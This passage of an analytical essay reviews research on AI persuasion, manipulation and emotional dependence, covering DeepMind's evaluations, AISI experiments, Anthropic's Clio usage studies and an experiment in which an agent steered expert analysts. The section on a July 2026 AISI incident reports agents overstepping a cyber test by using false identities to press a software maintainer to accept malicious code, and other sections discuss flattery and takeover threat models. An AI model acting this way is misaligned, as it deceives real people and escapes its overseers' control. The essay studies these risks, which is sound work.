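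The conversations were also short. El-Sayed and colleagues had considered long interactions a main reason AI persuasion is a new kind of risk, since a model can influence someone in steps too small to notice. A single session of five or more exchanges can barely test this. The study covered only one model and only text, and it left out companionship, romance and mental health, where emotional dependence is most likely.

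*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's announcement, describes the study as the first empirically validated toolkit for measuring this kind of manipulation "in the real world", but says in a note that the laboratory results do not necessarily predict real-world behavior. The evidence supports the note better than the description, and researchers still dispute how much influence persists outside the laboratory. The company released its materials so that others can repeat the work, and it plans to study audio, video and AI agents.

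### The verdicts on Gemini

Google DeepMind published its first assessment, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), in November 2025, four months before the full study. The report describes a smaller experiment with 610 people in the UK, who could sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the model was not close to the alert threshold and had not reached the critical level.

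Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, both with and without instructions to persuade. This had little effect on the verdict, because Google DeepMind relied mainly on efficacy, reasoning that its framework concerns capabilities and therefore outcome harm. This departs considerably from the 2024 taxonomy, which gave priority to process harm. The approach is defensible for a rule about severe harm, but it means that a model could use manipulative cues more and more often without approaching the threshold.

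The published evidence for this verdict was also narrow. It included no participants in India and didn't cover finance, where the later study found the model most effective.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a highest odds ratio for belief change of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. If 20 percent of people who read cards instead of talking to the model changed their minds, a ratio of 3.6 would mean that 47 percent of those who talked to it did. If only 2 percent of the card group did, it would mean about 7 percent. The model card gives neither the baseline nor the threshold, so an outsider cannot tell how far below the threshold the result was. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, made a similar complaint about the framework tests in general, which the company had summarized without details.

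Other developers have also started to publish assessments of harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes one alongside its assessments for weapons and cyberattacks.

For some later products, Google DeepMind has cited tests of related models. The model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refers to the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an August 2026 card for audio products (Google DeepMind, 2026) refers to the evaluations of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. This saves expensive testing and makes sense for hazards in areas like virology, where a weaker model is unlikely to be more dangerous than a stronger one.

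This approach makes less sense for manipulation, which depends on a model's manner as well as its capabilities. The framework calls for a new assessment when a model gains meaningful new capabilities, but the GPT-4o update of April 2025 became hazardous because the model's personality changed. Speech could matter too, since El-Sayed and colleagues list tone of voice among the features that make a system persuasive. The audio products in question translate and transcribe, so their risk is probably small. A spoken companion could pose more risk, and tests of typed conversations about petitions and investment funds would be a poor guide to its effects.

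## The UK AI Security Institute's experiments on human influence

Google DeepMind tests its own models for manipulation and decides which of its products need a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body with no model to sell, studies the same hazard. Its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. Its Human Influence team studies what AI can get people to do, whereas most safety research focuses on what a model can do. The team has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

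In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a member of the team, defined influence as getting someone to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't. She divided it into deception, persuasion and *relationship-seeking*, which means encouraging users to treat the model as a social partner. She put the number of participants at nearly 100,000, and AISI gave the lower figure a year later, so the two totals presumably cover different studies.

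Gausen said the team relies on experiments with people because automated tests can find a persuasive argument in a transcript but can't measure its effect. The effect depends on the user and can grow over weeks.

The team works with researchers at Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and other universities, and it draws on several disciplines. Its persuasion experiments use a distinction from political science between changing minds and mobilizing supporters, while its study of companionship takes its central idea from research on addiction. As a standing team, it can also build on its own results. When it compared AI with expert humans at changing opinions, it told the models to use the strategy that an earlier study had found most effective.

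### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, the team tested two common fears about AI persuasion, that models will become more persuasive as they get larger and that they will tailor their arguments to each person. AISI describes three experiments covering 19 models and more than 700 political issues, and nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that the models shifted people's views by about 10 points on a 100-point scale.

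Larger models were only somewhat more persuasive, and Simon reports that tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics did little. Training a model further for persuasion mattered more, raising its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*. The right instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. These are relative increases, so a 51 percent improvement would take a model from moving people by 10 points to moving them by about 15.

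The most persuasive models filled their answers with checkable claims, and the use of such claims accounted for roughly half of the explainable variation in persuasion between models. The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Fact-checking a model's answers needs no participants, but finding this link also required measuring how much the answers changed people's opinions.

The team found that further training could make a small, freely available model as persuasive as a large proprietary one. This matters for hazard lists because frontier safety frameworks apply to a developer's most capable models. A government that regulated only the largest models would miss this hazard. The finding on personalization is narrow, because a chatbot given someone's age and opinions still has much less information about them than one they have confided in for a year.

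### Opinions and actions

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions, although people worry mainly about its effects on behavior. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A model then tried for about seven minutes to persuade the participant to sign, while a control group talked to a model about a neutral topic. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

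The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organization behind the petition. Both actions take little effort or money, and nobody knows whether the results would carry over to a decision like refusing a vaccine.

The researchers found no sign that the methods best at changing opinions were also best at getting people to act. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, practically zero, across 15 combinations of models and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, this evidence is limited, since a correlation of 0.05 from 15 points is compatible with a true value of about 0.5.

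The evidence about the effect of giving people information is firmer. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the techniques. Signatures came mostly from people who already supported the petition, while opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported it.

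A developer that measured only opinions would therefore overlook a model that changes few minds but gets sympathizers to act. A campaign or an extremist group might find such a model more useful than one that changes minds, so Google DeepMind's choice to measure actions as well as beliefs seems sensible.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

OpenAI defined its abandoned persuasion levels by comparing models with human persuaders, and the upper levels looked almost impossible to test. AISI's researchers have since shown that quite extensive comparisons are possible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI or a human, without being told which. Three concerned British policy questions, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

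The human persuaders were skilled. They included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Others were the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. There were also canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

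| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, debaters came back to practice against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and no individual persuader did reliably better than the AI average.

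A much simpler change removed the gap. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and claims predicted persuasion better than words did. The AI apparently won by giving people more information than a human can type. (The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. They also blocked pasting, which a real campaigner with prepared text could use.)

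A reviewer reading one of these transcripts might well rate a long answer full of facts as helpful, but the experiment traced the AI's advantage to that same quality. A developer could therefore test shorter answers in political conversations as a remedy, though some users would lose information they want.

Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. These results give little support to the assumption companies sometimes make that users will notice when a chatbot gets things wrong.

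In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, most of the effects had faded. Among 2,782 people who rated their opinions again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. Opinions measured right after a conversation therefore overstate the lasting change several times over. However, an effect that lasts a day is enough for a fraudster or for a campaign on the eve of an election.

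### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

To study dependence, researchers need to follow people for longer than one conversation. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmest versions joked and claimed to have feelings and past experiences of their own.

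The researchers produced these versions with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity to make it warmer or subtracted to make it colder. A steering vector is harder for a user to override through conversation than a written instruction, and it let the researchers vary warmth by measured amounts.

Research on addiction distinguishes *liking* something from *wanting* it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, and by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4. But users of the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster over the month than that of people using the cold versions. Users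 of the warm versions also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future.

About 23 percent of participants came to like the chatbot less while wanting it more, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimated one additional case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, an increase of about 4 percentage points. The estimate was one additional case for every 11 people when they compared personal conversations with a warm version to political conversations with a cold one.

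These people were not clinically addicted. The classification depends on whether ratings rose or fell over the month, so fairly small changes can count. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when everyone knew they were about to lose access. The evidence for the estimate of one in 23 is moderate, with a p-value of 0.025 on a one-sided test.

The participants' behavior gives the ratings some support. At the end, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once.

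A month of conversations with a warm AI did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended up very slightly worse off emotionally than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Two of the results would have been hard to guess. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model, and the warmest version put people off. On a scale where 0 is the unmodified model and 1 is the warmest version, attachment peaked at about 0.5, and the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations also made little difference to attachment, although participants clearly noticed when it remembered them.

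A tester can score how warm an answer sounds, but can't tell from it whether people will tire of the model or miss it. A short live test with users will also mislead, because the warm version looks best at the start. Companies commonly train models on people's ratings of single conversations, which Kirk and colleagues argue overestimates how much users will approve of warmth later. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o would have had the same weakness. The study also bears on whether dependence belongs on lists of frontier-model hazards. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, and it still produced attachment.

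### Whether it happens outside the laboratory

*External validity* is how far an experimental result holds outside the experiment. The companionship study has fairly strong external validity because people already seek out such conversations. A third of its participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. The external validity of the persuasion experiments is more doubtful because the researchers paid people to listen.

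Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the laboratory results have not carried over to politics. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending but lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI persuasion should have produced a late swing toward the Republicans. He adds that none of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject drew much engagement from real audiences.

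The evidence from advertising is weak. The experiments found conversation to be powerful, and advertisements involve no conversation. The Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements, and nobody can observe what would have happened.

Tadepalli has better evidence from a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 percent of the people it contacted replied, and between 10 and 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At these rates, a campaign that texted a million voters would get 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations.

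Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, likewise thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Campaigns would welcome that saving, but these costs are far above those of the near-free persuasion that OpenAI worried about in 2023.

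Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues largely accept this point. They write that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey and that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

Other evidence suggests that laboratory tests may understate the danger. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) compares two tests of GPT-4o based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate written arguments, the model did better than about 78 percent of human contributors. When researchers from Zurich secretly deployed it on the forum itself, it did better than about 98 percent. Its comments used false identities, including that of a rape victim. The experiment was unethical, but Linch points out that people who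 use AI for harmful persuasion will also act unethically.

One forum of people who are willing to change their minds is still a narrow test. Overall, Linch thinks AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense, including building relationships and holding attention. For this estimate, Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments.

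Tadepalli and Simon's argument about attention applies best to outsiders such as campaigns and foreign governments, which have to interrupt people to get their attention. It applies much less to the companies that make chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to these systems every week, sometimes about politics, without being paid to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that a developer could tilt public debates by deciding which positions its models will argue for. A slant that arose by accident in training would reach the same users.

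### What would settle the dispute

Election results can't settle whether chatbots change people's votes. If 1.7 percent of the voters a chatbot texts reply, and it changes the votes of 10 percent of those who do, the average effect on everyone texted is 0.17 percentage points. An ordinary poll, with a margin of error of three points, could not detect an effect that small. A researcher comparing voters texted by the chatbot with voters left alone would need about 1.4 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

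It would be much easier to randomize people after they reply. Half would talk to the chatbot about the election and half about something neutral. With the same assumptions, about 400 people in each group would be enough, and recruiting them would take about 47,000 text messages. The reply rate would measure reach and the difference between the groups would measure persuasion, so the experiment would separate the two things the critics and the experimenters are arguing about.

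If the effect among people who replied was close to the laboratory figure, Tadepalli and Simon would be right about attention, and the hazard would be greater wherever AI companies already have people's attention. If the effect was close to zero, the paid experiments would be poor predictors of the effect even on people willing to talk. The researchers would also have to survey everyone again on election day, because the effects fade quickly.

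It is still unclear whether many small influences add up in people who choose to use chatbots. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues call for experiments with repeated conversations, and the four-week design of Kirk and colleagues would suit such experiments well. Nobody has yet published an experiment of this kind on political opinions at a scale close to that of these studies.

### The incident of July 2026

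In July 2026, an AI agent tried to influence real people during an AISI test that had nothing to do with persuasion. The test measured how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action aimed at real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press a maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code.

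The attempt failed because a human reviewer caught it. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent, not a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable one. AISI's security staff discovered the activity through unusual data transfers leaving its systems and contained it within about an hour.

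Behavioral scientists had anticipated this kind of danger in broad terms. Seven months earlier, Gausen had described influence over people as part of many other threats, including loss of control and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Her team had also tested deception in games where 16,000 people tried to keep a secret from an AI, and found that AI systems were better than humans at extracting the secret. But one team's expertise doesn't automatically change how another team sets up its tests, and the alarm in July came from ordinary security monitoring.

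The incident is a problem for lists that treat manipulation and cyberattacks as separate hazards. A test of hacking skill usually leaves out the people who guard a system, and a test of manipulation may ask participants about petitions and investments. An agent could appear safe on both tests and still persuade a reviewer to let it finish a technical task. OpenAI at least recognizes the combination in its research category for social engineering. Linch (2026) goes further in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, arguing that manipulation could be central to many of the earliest ways AI might take power from humans. If so, listing manipulation as one hazard among many would understate its importance.

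A separate category for influence is still worth keeping, because emotional dependence and slanted political answers involve no break-in and might never come up if influence were only a part of cybersecurity. A developer could keep the category and also include people in its other tests. In a cyber evaluation, for example, consenting volunteers could play the software maintainers inside a closed network, without knowing which messages came from an agent. The cyber team would learn whether the agent tries to deceive anyone, and the behavioral scientists would learn how often the deception succeeds.

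## Anthropic's search for societal harms in usage data

AISI's experiments put volunteers in situations that researchers have chosen. A company that runs a chatbot can also study what people do with it on their own, because it holds the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this. The tool, also called Clio, sorts and summarizes millions of conversations so that staff can look for patterns without reading what each person wrote. Anthropic reasoned that tests before release can only find problems somebody thought to test for.

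### How Clio works

1. A model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the topic or the task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out anything private.
2. Clio turns each note into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for notes with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the notes into groups. It places a chosen number of center points, assigns each note to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
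3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that still contain private information.
5. Clio arranges the groups, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

To check the sorting, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94 percent of them in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the company can easily afford to repeat it.

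Clio's privacy protections come with no mathematical guarantee. Anthropic audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in Clio's groups, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract private information from Clio's output.

These protections also make rare hazards harder to find. Clio discards groups below a minimum size, and *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, that minimum would exclude any pattern that appears in fewer than 1 in 2,000. When Anthropic investigates abuse, it turns off the minimum size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can then trace results to individual accounts.

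### What people still have to decide

Clio groups conversations according to the question an analyst asks. If the analyst asks what task the user wanted done, a conversation in which Claude agrees that the user's neighbors are spying on them might be grouped with ordinary advice about neighbors. An analyst who asked how Claude responded to unlikely beliefs would be much more likely to notice it. Someone also has to choose which of the thousands of groups to examine and decide whether their contents are harmful.

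Searching usage data works well when Anthropic already has a rule against the behavior. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Investigators concluded that the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation and banned them. A reviewer reading one conversation at a time would have missed the operation, because no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic staff used Clio to look for unforeseen harms in conversations about politics. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaign work, which Anthropic's rules already prohibited.

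Clio also exposed faults in the company's existing automated filters, which had flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons as harmful and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Emotional dependence and flattery usually don't involve a user breaking a rule, so researchers must first define them. A poor definition can hide the hazard even if every conversation is sorted correctly.

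### Emotional conversations

In June 2025 Anthropic published *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), its first large study of people who turn to Claude for emotional reasons. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called the study the company's first formal acknowledgment of this use. The researchers started with about 4.5 million conversations and identified 131,484, or 2.9 percent, as emotional, including requests for personal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship and romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent of all conversations.

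Claude resisted something the user had said or asked for in fewer than 10 percent of the supportive conversations, usually to protect the user. Users' language became slightly more positive by the end. Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but noted that people may describe a problem in their first messages and then discuss it more neutrally, which would make their language score as more positive even if the conversation hadn't helped.

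The study deliberately excluded delusions, conspiracy theories and extreme use. It also didn't follow individual users over time, so it provided little evidence about dependence. Because of these limits, which Anthropic acknowledged, the study didn't cover several of the hazards that had made the GPT-4o update alarming two months earlier. An average over 131,484 conversations can also improve while a few hundred people get much worse.

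### Conversations that may cost users their own judgment

A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for those people. It defines *situational disempowerment* as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgments that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might ask an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, then submit a comment that doesn't reflect her position.

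A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They divided it into three categories.

| Category | What a severe case looks like | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | Flattering agreement with what the user believes |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | Verdicts on another person's character |
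| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions, in several areas of life, to the AI | Complete scripts for the user to send or follow |

The team analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two categories were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe cases, at about 8 percent. In software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of use, the rate was below 1 percent.

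Sharma and colleagues multiply the 0.076 percent by an assumed 100 million conversations a day, which gives 76,000 severe cases daily. But a tester who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 47 percent chance of seeing none (0.99924¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.47). The hypothetical run of 100,000 conversations above would contain about 76 cases, and if they split evenly between persecution stories and claims to be a prophet, both groups would fall below the minimum of 50 and be dropped. A general search for patterns could therefore easily miss this hazard, so it helped that somebody looked for it specifically.

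The rates depend on how well a model classifies severity. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every moderate case as severe could still meet it. I trust the finding that severe cases are rare much more than the exact figure of 0.076 percent.

Anthropic also found some evidence of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018 percent, they had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had acted on a false belief still held it, so a company that waited for complaints would hear mainly from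 people who had realized something was wrong.

Moderate and severe cases also seemed to become more common in conversations that users submitted with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the kind of people who send feedback may also have changed, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

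Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation, much as ChatGPT users had preferred the flattering GPT-4o. A *preference model*, which scores answers during training, also sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score, although Anthropic had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. Training on these ratings and scores could therefore make disempowerment worse. Sharma and colleagues also consider a less worrying explanation, that people like to defer to someone else on some decisions.

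The researchers chose four warning signs (treating the AI as an authority, attachment, reliance and vulnerability) partly because these stood out in early analyses of the data. When they searched for users who called Claude "Master", they also found users who made Claude call *them* master. Clio let the researchers work at scale, but the three main categories came from a definition they had developed beforehand, drawing on psychological work on values and on Carl Rogers' approach to psychotherapy.

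### What the logs leave out

Usage logs reveal cases only after they have happened to someone. Tamkin and colleagues suggest using what is found in the logs to design tests for the next model, which would protect later users but not the people already affected.

The logs also come from one company, so the figure of 76,000 a day applies to another chatbot only if its users and its model behave similarly. Claude's users do a lot of programming, and Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic roleplay, so companion apps could have far higher rates of attachment. The published studies also exclude Anthropic's business customers and cover only consumer accounts.

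Clio cannot show what people do after they close the chat. A user may ignore the advice, or follow it and never mention the result. These studies also examined conversations one at a time, which makes dependence hard to detect. AISI's experiment with warm and cold chatbots followed the same people for four weeks and compared them with a control group. Usage logs have no control group, so they cannot show whether a user who reports leaving her husband on Claude's advice would have left him anyway.

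Outsiders can't check the results against the original conversations, which are private. But Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, so other researchers could test whether the categories work outside Anthropic by applying the prompts to public collections of chatbot conversations.

Despite these limits, usage data is one of the few sources that can help with the systemic layer of Weidinger and colleagues' framework. It covers enough people to reveal patterns across a population, but it doesn't measure effects on families, workplaces or elections.

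### An experiment with fifty analysts

In October 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that addressed one of these gaps, the lack of a comparison with what people would have decided otherwise. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 people experienced in causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

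Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists the task's four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and another was whether to count all farms equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, but participants didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

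Participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time on the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched in 60 percent of cases.

Wright's Gizmodo article gives the impression that the 86 percent covers all five decisions. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and statistically uncertain (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the four earlier decisions predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The agent apparently influenced the conclusion mostly through the analysis that led to it, but this result was exploratory and needs confirmation.

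When participants explained their choices, 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had made, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Wright concludes that they were apparently unaware of its influence, but Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. People justifying a decision normally give reasons and may not think to say where they heard them. Still, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, so a survey that asked analysts how much the AI had influenced them would probably understate its influence.

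KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This matters little for the 72-point effect, but somewhat more for the borderline results.

Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were defensible. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. Telling analysts to work alone would therefore remove the agent's influence but make their work considerably worse. The researchers suggest that agents could instead present the best case for both options, or ask for the user's view first. The hazard they describe is mainly collective, because if thousands of analysts use the same model, their agreement may reflect the model's tendencies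 but look like independent confirmation.

Experience and self-rated expertise did not reliably protect participants. However, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), a think-aloud study of 20 professionals, found that experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinized the agent's output. Both studies are small, but their findings may be compatible. The think-aloud task allowed invalid solutions, which an expert can recognize, while the farming decisions had no wrong answer.

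An analysis of usage logs might well have missed this hazard. The agent made honest arguments during a technical task, and the filter in Sharma and colleagues' study was designed to remove purely technical work before the search for harm. Professional analysts would also often use business accounts, which the published studies exclude.

### The team and its influence on releases

Much of the work on usage data comes from Anthropic's Societal Impacts team. In late 2025, nine of the company's more than 2,000 employees were on the team, according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile in The Verge. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) credits the experiment with analysts to a different group, the Alignment team, although Tamkin had also been a lead author of the Clio paper.

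The team studies societal harms, but it is not clearly a group of social scientists. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Anthropic Societal Impacts team* describes it as a technical research team that works closely with the company's policy and safeguards staff. Its founder, Deep Ganguli, has a doctorate in computational neuroscience. Another member, Saffron Huang, studied applied mathematics and computer science with a minor in government and had worked at AISI, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Saffron Huang*. People with largely technical training can evidently study societal hazards when that is their job.

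Ganguli told The Verge that he looks for "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have incentives not to publicize. The Verge found no direct equivalent of his team at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other large competitors. Anthropic did publish the finding that users like some of the conversations most likely to weaken their judgment, which is fairly good evidence that the team can report unwelcome results but weaker evidence that the company acts on them. The team struggles to ensure that its findings influence products, according to a summary of *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025), an episode of The Verge's podcast *Decoder*.

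Anthropic merged its Societal Impacts team, its economic researchers and its Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, into the new Anthropic Institute. EgoistAI's *The Anthropic Institute* dates the merger to March 2026. Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, leads the institute. Anthropic says the institute's staff includes machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists, and that it aims to tell the world what the company is learning and to work with outsiders on the risks. The merger puts people who study users alongside people who test dangerous capabilities, which could help with hazards that involve both. But publishing research is a different role from approving a launch, and it is unclear whether the institute's findings could delay a release.

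At the end of 2025, Anthropic's main list of severe hazards still did not cover the team's subject, and included neither manipulation nor emotional dependence. Anthropic had published its study of emotional conversations six months earlier. But it said it was using the results in work with ThroughLine, an organization that specializes in online crisis support.

Anthropic can act more directly on findings about abuse than on findings about Claude's own behavior. When Clio reveals a spam network, Trust and Safety staff can check the accounts and ban them. If Clio shows that Claude has told people they are prophets, the remedy is to change how the company trains the model.

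## Experiments on whether the choice of people changes what is found

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team has mostly technical training but finds societal hazards, and OpenAI does not describe the testers who sensed a fault in GPT-4o as psychologists. Neither case shows what a different team would have found, because nobody gave a second team the same task. Researchers have made few such comparisons for AI, and most vary the testers' demographics, such as race or gender, rather than their disciplinary training. A Black engineer may recognize an insult that a white engineer misses, even if neither has learned how to measure emotional dependence.

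### Testers and raters from the targeted group

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying to make it break its safety rules. Testers who choose their own approach tend to return to familiar or easy faults, so a program wrote the instructions for each conversation from a template. The template had up to five items: the rule to break, how aggressive to be, what to pretend to use the chatbot for, a topic of the tester's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. Random combinations of these items spread the testers across the area the researchers wanted to cover.

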